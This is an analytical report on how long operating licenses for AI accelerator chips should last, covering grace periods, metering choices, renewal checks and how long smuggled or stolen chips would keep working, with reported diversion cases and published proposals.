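# How long an AI chip's operating license should last: validity and grace periods

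## What an operating license is and which times must be set

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed digital permission that lets the chip run for a limited time or a limited amount of work. When it runs out and no new one arrives, the chip stops. Researchers proposed such licenses in early 2024, chiefly to make smuggled and stolen chips useless. Anyone building the scheme must decide how long one license should last, and that decision requires several others.

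The AI chips in this report are AI accelerators, data-center processors built for training and inference. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from American designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Training develops a model by processing vast datasets, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers for users, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Both require an enormous number of calculations in parallel.

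The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries since 2022 because it fears what a hostile government or group might do with very capable AI. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists mass surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons as threats.

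Diversion means moving a chip to a place or a user that its export terms forbid, by smuggling, resale or theft. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). A Chinese company that rents a chip in Singapore and uses it over the internet has not diverted it, because the chip has not moved. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule against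 that kind of access.

An export license is a government's permission for a shipment, while an operating license acts on the chip itself, repeatedly, for as long as the scheme lasts. Commerce's November rules, for example, require an export license for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). After the chips arrive, the export license has no effect on the hardware. A buyer who resells the chips may be breaking the law, but they will work just as well for the next owner. The two licenses can be combined. CNAS suggested tying an early form of operating license to the terms of the export license, so that an exporter could ship to a risky country and the chips would run only while the buyer kept to those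 terms.

### One cycle of a license

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. In this design, the license is a small file that contains the chip's identification number, the license's own serial number, and the amount of work the chip may do. The issuer, such as a regulator or the chip's maker, signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. The chip carries the matching public key, which lets it check a signature but not produce one.

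1. On starting up, the chip verifies its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It tests what it finds. The chip number must match, the serial number must be higher than that of any license used before, the allowance must make sense, and the signature must be genuine.
3. If the license passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. It then works normally.
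4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. Before the meter reaches zero, the owner asks for another license. Petrie's simplest version is an email or a web form listing the chips' numbers, perhaps with their location and purpose. The issuer approves the request, signs new files and sends them back.
6. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next license. If it finds one, the cycle starts over. If not, it reports an error and refuses all work until somebody supplies a valid file.

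None of this needs a live connection, so it also works for "air-gapped" sites, which keep their machines off the internet and can carry the files in by hand.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, because every chip can count them and they track running time closely. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, 30 days is about 3.9 × 10^15 cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) instead suggests a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

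The choice of meter affects smuggling. A license that expires on a calendar date runs down while the chip sits in a crate, whereas one that counts work does not, but the calendar date requires a clock that the holder cannot set back. In Petrie's version, switching the chip off also erases whatever remains of the current license, so a lawful owner who restarts a machine on day 5 of 30 loses 25 days. A thief loses the remaining time too, because the chip must be unplugged to be carried away, and can restart it only with another stored license.

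The cycle also assumes that the chip can resist tampering by someone with physical access to it. If that person disables the chip's meter, the length of the license makes no difference. Petrie calls for firmware that an attacker cannot alter or roll back to an older version, and for memory that an attacker cannot rewrite. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip already on the market, has these features. Physical attacks would remain possible, although Petrie expects them to be costly and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

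### Expiry in place of a stop signal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a license that expires is the only reliable form of remote off switch. The alternative is to let every chip run and send a "stop" command to the ones that go missing, so that lawful owners never have to renew anything. The paper rejects this because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device, and so can block the command. A smuggler could do this just by leaving the network cable unplugged.

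A smuggler can defeat a stop signal by blocking it, but a chip that needs a license halts if no new one arrives before the old one expires. To keep the chip running, the smuggler must obtain a new license with a signature that only the issuer can make, which means stealing the issuer's key or deceiving the issuer. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license to protect against key theft.

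The drawback of the reversal is that a chip cannot detect why a new license has not arrived. The issuer's server may be down, the owner's staff may have forgotten to apply, or the chip may be in a warehouse in Shenzhen, and in each case the meter reaches zero and the work stops. Expiry is also slow. An issuer that learns of a theft can only decline to sign the next license and wait for the current one to run out.

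The issuer must also learn of the theft before it can refuse renewal. The detection lag (D) is the time from diversion until the issuer knows enough to refuse, and the exposure time is how long the chip keeps working after diversion. A renewal request alone does not reveal diversion because, as Petrie points out, a smuggler can file a false application. The issuer may therefore require a renewal check, which is evidence it demands before signing, such as proof of the chip's location or the result of an inspection. The chance that one check exposes a diverted chip is its catch rate (p). If the catch rate is near zero and the issuer gets no tip from elsewhere, a smuggler could renew the chip's license every month for as long as the chip works.

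### Four settings and one chip

Suppose a chip in a lawful data center abroad runs on licenses that each last 30 calendar days. The scheme's designer must set four things. The values here are only illustrative.

| Setting | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity period (T) | How long one license lets the chip run | 30 days |
| Moment of renewal | When the owner first asks for the next license | Day 20 |
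| License stock | Unused licenses that the owner already holds for the chip | None at the start |
| Grace period (G) | Time after expiry during which the chip still runs | 5 days |

In an ordinary month, the owner applies on day 20, and the new license arrives within hours and stays in the chip's memory until the old one expires on day 30. If the request fails, the owner can try again until the lapse on day 35, when the grace period ends and the chip stops. The renewal margin (M) is the time from the first attempt to the lapse. Here it is 15 days, the 10 left on the license plus 5 of grace. Any fault that the owner and the issuer can repair within 15 days causes no loss of computing time.

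Now suppose a dishonest owner sells the chip to a forbidden buyer on day 12 but keeps filing renewals for it. If the issuer finds out on day 16, it refuses the renewal request on day 20, and the chip stops on day 35, after 23 days with the buyer. If the issuer finds out on day 24, it has already signed the next license. The chip then runs through day 60 and the grace period that follows, and stops on day 65, after 53 days with the buyer, which is 30 more than if the issuer had found out eight days earlier.

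Setting the validity period alone makes little sense, because an owner can hold more than one license at a time. Asking early protects an honest owner against a failed renewal, but it also gives the chip a spare license for ten days in every thirty. An owner who receives twelve 30-day licenses at once effectively has a 360-day license. Petrie wants chips to store several licenses so that work is not interrupted, but also sees the danger of stockpiling. Petrie therefore proposes that, before the issuer grants more licenses, the chip must send a signed report on its own state proving that it has used up the earlier ones.

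The grace period involves the most direct trade-off, because each added day gives another day of use to both an honest owner with a broken connection and a smuggler. Petrie's design has no grace period, so the chip halts when the meter reaches zero. A designer could soften that by letting the chip fall back to limited use. Petrie and colleagues discuss a "baseline ruleset", a set of small or known-safe computations that a chip could always perform, even without a license. They see it partly as a limit on the issuer, who could otherwise shut down other people's machines.

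The hardware may also limit how short the validity period can be. Petrie would record used licenses securely in the chip's spare one-time fuses, of which there may be only tens or hundreds. If each license uses one fuse, 100 spare fuses would last a little over eight years with 30-day licenses, which is probably long enough, but only 100 days with daily licenses. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie's alternative is to have the chip generate a fresh random request at each start and wait for the issuer to sign it. This removes the limit, but the machine then needs an answer from the issuer every time it restarts.

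A shorter validity period reduces how long a smuggled or stolen chip stays useful. It also makes lawful owners renew more often, and each renewal is another chance for a fault to stop their machines.

### Origin of the proposal and its standing in December 2026

Two reports of January 2024 introduced the idea for AI chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers at CNAS named it an "operating license" and described an on-chip security module that would stop the chip from working without a periodically renewed key from the manufacturer or a regulator. They compared this to product keys for commercial software and noted that some companies already sell hardware under this kind of license. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described much the same mechanism and called it "offline licensing". Petrie followed within months with a design meant to show how little new hardware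 a first version would need.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a wider use for operating licenses, as a "pause button". Governments or an international body could halt large-scale AI development by withholding renewals from everybody, a use Petrie had already mentioned. This doesn't require finding that a particular chip has gone astray, so how long the halt takes depends on the time left on existing licenses and not on the detection lag.

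No government appears to require operating licenses for AI chips as of early December 2026. Measures in force or in preparation mostly concern where chips go and how to locate them. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for government audits. This is a company's condition on its customers, and it requires proof of location, not permission to run. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating as part of the annual defense bill, would likewise require a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

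The nearest thing to a legal requirement is a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he was preparing a bill to keep chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he now intends to introduce legislation in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with verification before a chip could connect.

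## The durations that have been proposed

Every published figure for the length of an operating license comes from a research paper, and the figures range from half a day to three months. Most are examples chosen to show how a mechanism would work. The few that come with an argument are based on memory space, broken connections or software bugs. None is based on how long smuggling goes unnoticed, although stopping smuggled chips is a main purpose of the license.

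### How memory on the chip limits the length

The earliest figure is in Petrie's 2024 design, which includes a sample license for 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use that up in 6.8 days. Petrie doesn't explain the number, which is probably just a round one. Petrie's only guidance on choosing a real allowance is that it should spare owners as much paperwork as possible while still allowing chips to be halted in an emergency.

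Weekly licenses might not be possible on the chips Petrie considers, because each license uses up at least one of the chip's spare one-time fuses. The shortest workable validity period is therefore the chip's service life divided by its number of spare fuses. Over five years, 100 fuses allow one license every 18 days.

That minimum is very uncertain because Petrie had to guess the number of spare fuses. Nvidia presumably knows how many the H100 has left, but Petrie could not tell from public documents. Ten fuses would raise the minimum to six months, and 300 would lower it to six days. The hardware in chips already in data centers might therefore permit weekly licenses, or it might rule out anything much shorter than half a year.

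Restarts raise the minimum license length further, because each one discards the current license and uses up another fuse. Take a chip with 100 fuses and 18-day licenses whose owner restarts it every 30 days. It uses two licenses in each 30-day stretch, one that runs its full 18 days and one that the restart cuts off after 12. The fuses last about four years instead of five, after which the chip cannot accept another license.

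A chip designed for licensing from the start can avoid this problem. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each chip. Each block checks licenses independently and controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. In one version, each block records its used licenses in antifuses, another kind of write-once memory. Petrie calculates that 2,000 antifuse bits would cover daily licenses for five years, which is about 1,826 licenses and leaves some 170 bits for restarts. Petrie assumes daily licenses in order to estimate the memory needed, and does not argue that owners should renew every day.

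The main version of the security block keeps no record of used licenses. Each license is issued in response to a fresh random number from the block, as in Petrie's 2024 alternative for chips without suitable memory, so memory doesn't limit how short a license's duration can be.

A third version does have a minimum duration. It avoids cryptography, in case somebody breaks the codes, and relies on 10,000 secret bits that the block shares with the issuer. Each request names 50 of those bits at random, and the license consists of their values. Anyone who sees a license therefore learns 50 bits of the secret, so Petrie proposes monthly licenses to slow the leak. Five years would take roughly 100 licenses, allowing for some restarts, and reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker would then know about half of the 50 bits in any new request and would have to guess the other 25, which have some 33 million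 possible combinations. Trying them all would take about a year, because each attempt has a built-in one-second delay.

Daily licenses would make this version easy to break. After a year, an attacker who had collected every license would lack only about eight of the 50 bits and could try every combination of those in a little over four minutes. The monthly figure is one of the few backed by a real argument, but that argument applies only to this kind of block.

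### Time to repair a broken connection

In the 2025 paper, Petrie's only general recommendation on length is that a license should stay valid long enough, "e.g., days", to restore contact by another route if the connection between the chips and the issuer is severed. Petrie also suggests planning for emergency channels such as satellite links, or for carrying the data by hand on storage devices.

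This is an argument for a minimum duration, and it would support weeks or months equally well. It also applies more to how long before expiry an owner renews than to how long the license lasts. An owner with a seven-day license who first applies for renewal an hour before it expires has one hour to deal with an outage, unless there is a grace period. Short licenses can still provide a margin of days. In Petrie's security blocks, each valid license adds to the allowance already there, so an owner could load several daily licenses in a row. The issuer would have to permit that, and a smuggler who obtained the chip could use the remaining allowance as long as the chip stayed powered.

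The shortest figure anywhere, two licenses a day, comes from a footnote in the same paper. Petrie was estimating the chance that a block's random number would ever match one the issuer had already approved, which has nothing to do with outages. The calculation assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licenses a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licenses. Petrie gives 36 trillion, about ten times too many, but with 128-bit random numbers the chance of a match is negligible either way. The high renewal rate makes the estimate more cautious, and it would be wrong to cite it as a proposal for half-day licenses.

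### Firmware that expires after one to three months

The longest proposed durations come from a three-part 2025 series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In this scheme, an AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which checks what the chip does and can stop it. In the first part, Petrie and colleagues suggest that this processor should block the chip unless its owner regularly installs new firmware, "e.g., every three months". They would make the interval programmable so that it could be shortened or lengthened later.

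The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), has the fullest treatment. It describes a hypothetical treaty under which major states jointly set rules for AI chips and sign each firmware update that contains them. Each update states its own lifetime, "for example three months", so that an owner who dislikes a new rule can't simply keep the old firmware. A clock on the device tracks this lifetime, and if it runs out before the owner installs a newer update, the device locks down. The device could instead fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset, though Aarne and Petrie expect that to be very hard to build into early versions.

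They would vary the length over time. The first firmware might last only a month, so that owners would have to install bug fixes quickly. Lifetimes could grow once the firmware proved stable, but might have to shrink again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. This is a sensible argument for starting short, and an operating license could follow the same schedule. But shortening the lifetime takes time, because an owner who has just installed three-month firmware can put off installing a new one-month version until the three months are over.

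A deadline also gives power to whoever can withhold a signature. If every state must sign and one refuses, all the devices eventually lock down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, perhaps a majority or even a single state, extend the life of the current firmware. The stated lifetime is then no longer a reliable maximum. A state that had agreed to stricter rules could secretly extend the old firmware for its own data centers, and the devices there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but brings back the risk of deadlock. An issuer of operating licenses would face a similar choice if it let anyone else extend a license in an emergency.

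Unlike an operating license, a firmware update is normally the same for every device, so a smuggler can install it too. Firmware that expires after one month keeps the rules current on a diverted chip, but it does not stop the chip from working unless the new rules include a restriction that does, such as a location check. The one-month and three-month figures are therefore weak evidence for how long a license meant to prevent diversion should last.

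*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the series, combines the two ideas. Each license would specify the oldest firmware version that the chip may run, and the chip would stop if it went too long without a license. The example period is again three months, which would let an owner put off an unwelcome update for that long. Petrie and Aarne note that shorter licenses bring in new rules sooner, but that very frequent renewals become a significant burden on operators.

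Their suggested remedy is a data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only. Licenses could then enter a closed-off data center automatically without giving secrets a way out, which would make short licenses much less burdensome for the most security-conscious owners. This works if the issuer can prepare licenses in advance, as with the serial numbers in Petrie's 2024 design. It does not work with the random numbers in Petrie's 2025 design, because the chip must first send out about 10 kilobytes of requests. It also does not help if the issuer wants a fresh report from the chip before renewing. Whether automation makes frequent renewal easy therefore depends on the license design.

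### Calendar time, running time or computation

A license length such as "30 days" is incomplete without a rule for what counts as a day. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reproduces a list of possible measures from the RAND report on offline licensing: calendar time, time switched on, energy consumed, arithmetic operations, and data moved to and from memory. The main choice is between calendar time, time switched on, and arithmetic operations.

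Suppose an issuer wants a license to last 30 days on a chip that can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Running at full speed for 30 days, the chip would perform 2.6 × 10^21 operations. Real workloads seldom keep a chip fully busy, so suppose this chip averages 40 percent of its maximum.

| | Calendar time | Running time | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip at 40 percent of maximum, always on | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 75 days |
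| License kept unused for two months | Expires | Keeps its full value | Keeps its full value |
| What the chip needs | A secure clock that keeps going without power | A secure count of clock cycles | A secure count of operations |

Only a calendar-time limit gives the issuer a date by which the chip must stop. Petrie and Aarne point out that with a cycle counter, an owner can secretly leave a chip unused to save up its allowance, though usage reports might reduce the risk. An owner can also store license files outside the chip. A file for 10^15 cycles will allow just as many in three years as it does today, unless it also has an expiry date.

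Governments restrict these chips because of what people can compute with them, and a license measured in operations instead of time limits that directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a license as a finite budget of operations, which a regulator would set, because its goal is to prevent very large training runs. For a smuggled chip, the choice between operations and time may matter less than it seems, because a buyer who has paid a smuggler's price will probably keep the chip busy.

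Simpler meters are more practical. A count of clock cycles is available on every chip, and Petrie notes that the issuer's firmware could check for tampering by comparing separate clocks on the same chip. Counting operations securely is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks it as the most technically ambitious proposal for monitoring chips and notes that no working prototypes exist. The designer must also decide which operations to count. Chips have separate circuits for floating-point and integer arithmetic, and a license that metered only one would encourage owners to use the other.

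Cycles are still an imperfect measure of time. An owner who halves the chip's clock speed doubles the number of days a license lasts, though the chip then does half as much work per day. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design count operations, yet Petrie describes their licenses as lasting days or months. To convert operations into days, the issuer must assume how busy the chip will be. Blocks on heavily used paths would also run out sooner than others, and the first essential block to reach zero would spoil the chip's work.

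Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a license cover a fixed amount of computation or clock time, and add that it could state when it expires. A chip that enforced both a computation limit and an expiry date would stop at whichever came first. The license holder could do only a fixed amount of work before the expiry date and could not save unused computation for later. The chip would need trustworthy meters for both computation and time.

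Scher and Thiergart do not give a number for either limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the amount per license as an open research question. The published figures include no yearly license, and the only weekly one is Petrie's sample.

| Proposal | Duration | Unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024: sample license | About a week | Clock cycles | Illustration only |
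| Petrie, 2024: calculated minimum for 100 fuses over five years | 18 days | Clock cycles | One fuse per license |
| Petrie, 2025: general advice | "Days" | Operations, described as time | Recommended, to allow repair of a broken connection |
| Petrie, 2025: footnote | Half a day | Operations, described as time | Assumption in a calculation |
| Petrie, 2025: blocks with antifuse records | One day | Operations, described as time | Assumption for sizing the memory |
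| Petrie, 2025: blocks without cryptography | One month | Operations, described as time | Argued for, to slow the leak of a shared secret |
| Petrie and colleagues: firmware | Three months | Time, meter not specified | Example of how to keep rules and security current |
| Petrie and Aarne: license tied to firmware version | Three months | Calendar time or clock cycles | Example of how long an owner could ignore an update |
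| Aarne and Petrie: ordinary firmware | Three months | Calendar time | Example of how to keep every device under the latest rules |
| Aarne and Petrie: first firmware versions | One month | Calendar time | Example, with an argument for starting short so that owners install repairs quickly |

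## How long a diverted chip keeps working

How long a diverted chip keeps working depends mostly on what the issuer does at renewal. If the issuer renews on request until it hears of a problem, short licenses help little unless it hears quickly. If each renewal includes a check with a real chance of detecting the diversion, shortening the validity period proportionally shortens the time the chip keeps working. The arithmetic is simplest if owners renew exactly at expiry and hold no licenses in reserve.

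### Renewal on request until somebody finds out

If an issuer signs every request unless it has a reason to refuse, a diverted chip keeps getting licenses throughout the detection lag (D), until the issuer learns of the diversion. It might learn from a theft report, a tip, or, as Petrie suggests, a random inspection that finds the chips missing. After that, the chip can still run for the rest of its current license and any grace period (G).

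The remainder is close to zero if the issuer finds out just before expiry, and close to the full validity period (T) if it finds out just after signing. If every moment in the cycle is equally likely, the average remainder is half a period:

- Average exposure = D + T/2 + G
- Worst case = D + T + G

With no grace period, the averages come out as follows.

| Detection lag | 90-day licenses | 7-day licenses | Reduction |
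|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 345 days | 303.5 days | 12 percent |
| 3 days | 48 days | 6.5 days | 86 percent |

Shorter licenses cut the time a diverted chip keeps working by 41.5 days in both rows. That hardly matters to a smuggler when discovery takes 300 days, since the smuggler still gets ten months of use, but it removes most of the smuggler's gain when discovery takes three days.

The formula for the average uses the average detection lag, so it still works when the lag differs from chip to chip. But the average can hide large differences in how much shorter licenses help. Suppose half of all diverted chips are stolen from honest owners, who report the loss after 3 days, and the other half are sold by dishonest owners and go unnoticed for 597 days. The average lag is again 300 days. Switching from 90-day to 7-day licenses cuts the average time a stolen chip keeps working from 48 days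 to 6.5, but for a sold chip only from 642 days to 600.5. Under this kind of renewal, short licenses are mainly a defense against theft. If nobody ever discovers a diversion, the validity period makes no difference.

### Renewal that includes a check

An issuer that receives no outside information can still demand evidence before each renewal. CNAS, for example, would use the operating license against a chip's user who refuses to take part in a legally required verification process. Each check exposes a diverted chip with probability p, the catch rate.

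At a catch rate of 20 percent, the issuer needs five checks on average to expose the chip, and in general it needs 1/p. Diversion happens halfway through a license on average, so the first check comes after half a period and each later one after a full period. Five checks therefore take T/2 + 4T, or 4.5 periods. The general formula is:

- Average exposure = T(1/p − 1/2) + G

| Catch rate per check | 7-day licenses | 30-day licenses | 90-day licenses |
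|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 3.5 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 50 percent | 10.5 days | 45 days | 135 days |
| 20 percent | 31.5 days | 135 days | 405 days |
| 5 percent | 136.5 days | 585 days | 1,755 days |

Here all of the exposure except the grace period is proportional to the validity period, so a license a quarter as long means roughly a quarter of the exposure. Even a weak check is useful if the issuer repeats it often enough, but there is no upper limit on how long a diverted chip can keep running. If each check catches 20 percent of diverted chips, about 11 percent get through ten checks in a row. Such a chip typically runs for at least 315 days with 30-day licenses and at least 73.5 days with 7-day licenses. A real issuer would also receive tips and theft reports, and would refuse renewal after the first tip, theft report or failed check.

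Nuclear inspectors face the same trade-off between how often they check and how well. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) modeled how long an illegal activity at a nuclear site would go undetected, given the number of inspections per year and the chance that an inspection misses it. They concluded that a few good inspections can guarantee the same detection time as many poor ones. For chips, a check every 30 days that catches a diverted chip 50 percent of the time and a check every ten days that catches it 20 percent of the time both let the chip work for an average of 45 days after diversion.

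Shorter licenses reduce exposure only if the issuer can keep up the same level of checking at every renewal. Suppose an issuer has enough staff to visit one site in five each month, chosen at random, and every visit to a site with a diverted chip detects it. With 30-day licenses, each renewal has a 20 percent chance of catching a diverted chip, and the chip keeps working for 135 days on average. With 7-day licenses and the same staff, the chance at each renewal drops to 4.7 percent, and the average rises to 146.5 days. Each site still gets a visit every 150 days on average, but the gaps between visits are less even, and a diversion is more likely to fall into a long one.

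An automatic location test might be cheap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the chip answers cryptographic challenges from servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Such a test has to work even if the chip's owner tries to defeat it, which *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes a basic requirement.

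Website certificates provide some measured evidence. A certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, and browsers accept it until it expires. When a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate and can use it to impersonate the site. The previous owner can't renew it, because renewal requires proving control of the domain, so the catch rate is close to 100 percent. The formula then gives an average exposure of 199 days for 398-day certificates and 45 days for 90-day certificates, a reduction of 77 percent.

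*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) studied a decade of certificate records and estimated that this same change would cut such access by 75 percent. It estimated a smaller reduction, 29 to 67 percent, in the total number of days on which outdated certificates remain valid, probably in part because many certificates already lasted only 90 days. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) measured how long outdated certificates stay in use. It followed some 7,300 certificates whose domains had been registered again and found that servers kept presenting the old certificate for a median of 49 days.

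The example of web certificates supports short operating licenses only to the extent that a chip's renewal check is as hard to fool as a test of who controls a domain. No published design for operating licenses demonstrates a check that hard to fool.

### A smuggler who chooses the date

Both averages assume that diversion happens at a random point in the license cycle. A smuggler can get more use from a chip by moving it immediately after a renewal, when the full license period remains.

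Diverting a chip just after its license is renewed helps a smuggler most when discovery is fast. With 90-day licenses and a detection lag of three days, the chip runs for 90 days instead of an average of 48. With 7-day licenses, it runs for 7 days instead of an average of 6.5. An issuer that expects quick discovery should therefore plan for a full license period of exposure rather than half a period. If discovery takes 300 days, the choice of date matters much less, because the smuggler cannot control where in a later cycle the discovery falls.

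When renewal includes a check, diverting a chip just after it renews delays the first check by half a license period on average, compared with diverting it at a random time. Average exposure becomes T/p + G, where T is the license period, p is the catch rate per check, and G is the grace period. At a catch rate of 20 percent, exposure before adding the grace period is 150 days instead of 135 for 30-day licenses, and 35 days instead of 31.5 for 7-day licenses.

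Ma and colleagues describe the same trick with certificates. A buyer can register a domain, obtain a certificate that lasts 13 months, and return the domain for a full refund. The buyer can then impersonate the next owner's site for about a year at almost no cost.

Avenhaus and Krieger treat the timing of inspections as a game, because a site's operator may plan a violation strategically and may use knowledge of the inspections already carried out. Nuclear authorities respond by making some inspections unannounced. Renewal checks are predictable, since the owner knows the date as soon as the license arrives. An issuer could add surprise checks between renewals to detect diversion sooner, but the chip would still run until its license expired. If a surprise check on day 10 of a 90-day license found that a chip had been diverted, the smuggler could still use it for 80 more days, compared with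 at most a week if licenses lasted seven days.

### A deception that works every time

The formula for repeated checks also assumes that each check has an independent chance of exposing the diversion. This is the weakest assumption, because a smuggler who has fooled the issuer once will probably use the same method again.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. They allegedly placed some in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection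 after using a hair dryer to help move labels and serial numbers.

The indictment dates that second inspection to December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. The charges against the other two remain allegations. Prosecutors also say that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits and helped produce false leases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). More frequent audits would not expose a diversion if the auditor were on the smuggler's side.

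Suppose the first check exposes 20 percent of diverted chips because one smuggler in five is careless and the other four have a method that never fails. Later checks expose no more chips, so the other 80 percent run indefinitely whether licenses last a week or a year. If each check had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing each chip, ten checks would expose 89 percent of them.

A less extreme mixture also raises average exposure a lot. Suppose half the smugglers face a catch rate of 38 percent per check and the other half 2 percent. The first check still catches 20 percent of the chips overall, so an issuer that tested its check once couldn't distinguish this mixture from a uniform 20 percent rate. But catching a chip takes 2.6 checks on average in the first group and 50 in the second, for an overall average of about 26. With 30-day licenses, average exposure is then 774 days, compared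 with 135 under the uniform rate. With 7-day licenses, it is 181 days, compared with 31.5. Shorter licenses still reduce exposure proportionally, but an estimate based on the catch rate from a single trial would be far too low.

Location tests can fail in the same way. Scher and Thiergart identify the main weakness as the private key that the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location, presumably at each renewal.

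The best remedy is probably to vary the checks, so that one deception does not defeat them all. A replica may satisfy an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, but it cannot sign a random number that the inspector supplies on the spot. If an issuer alternated remote location tests with visits that included this signing test, a smuggler would have to defeat both.

Diverting many chips together can also make them easier to catch, provided their chances of passing a check are independent. If 20 diverted chips each face a separate 20 percent chance of exposure, the probability that all of them pass the first check is only about 1 percent. An issuer that investigated the whole batch after one failure would find it almost at once. Baker and colleagues make a related point about chips that have to report their location: if many stopped reporting together, that would alert the authorities.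 The issuer loses this advantage when one deception covers the whole batch, such as a warehouse full of replicas. The issuer must also accept false alarms, because an honest owner's chip will sometimes fail a test.

### Licenses signed ahead of need

Lawful owners will apply for renewal before expiry to protect themselves against faults, and each day of early renewal adds a day to how long a diverted chip can keep working. If an owner applies ten days before expiry, the issuer has to discover the diversion ten days sooner to refuse the next license.

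The renewal margin (M) covers both the early days and the grace period, so it simply replaces G in both formulas:

- Renewal on request: D + T/2 + M
- Renewal with a check: T(1/p − 1/2) + M

With 30-day licenses renewed on request and a 15-day margin, a diverted chip keeps working for an average of D + 30 days, where D is the number of days until the diversion is discovered. Without the margin, the time after discovery would average 15 days. With the 15-day margin, a seven-day license reduces the total to D + 18.5 days, and a one-day license reduces it to D + 15.5. In this example, once licenses are shorter than about two weeks, most of the time after discovery comes from the margin, so shortening them further brings little benefit.

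A stock of unused licenses has the same effect but adds whole license periods. An owner who always keeps 12 unused weekly licenses has 84 days of extra running time for each chip. With a detection lag of three days, average exposure is 90.5 days, nearly double the 48 days under a single 90-day license with no stock. The issuer therefore has to limit the total running time it signs in advance, however long each license lasts.

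Petrie proposes to limit stockpiling by requiring a signed report from the chip that it has used its earlier licenses. This would keep the stock small but would not reveal where the chip had used them. However, each license names one chip, so a smuggler cannot extend the life of a stolen chip with licenses for others.

### Chips that lose their allowance at power-off

In the formulas so far, a chip can arrive at its new location with time left on its license. In Petrie's 2025 design, an ordinary shipment erases that time, because each security block sets its allowance to zero when the power comes on. Licenses saved earlier don't work either, because they match old random numbers.

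In Petrie's 2024 design, stored license files still work after a restart, so a chip diverted with three 30-day files can run for up to 90 days. The limit on how many licenses can be stored is therefore more important in this design.

Making a chip lose its unused allowance at power-off protects against plain theft better than a short validity period does. The stolen chip does not work at its destination, even if nobody has noticed the theft, whether its license was weekly or yearly. The thief needs a new license, and an honest owner has no reason to request one for a chip that is gone.

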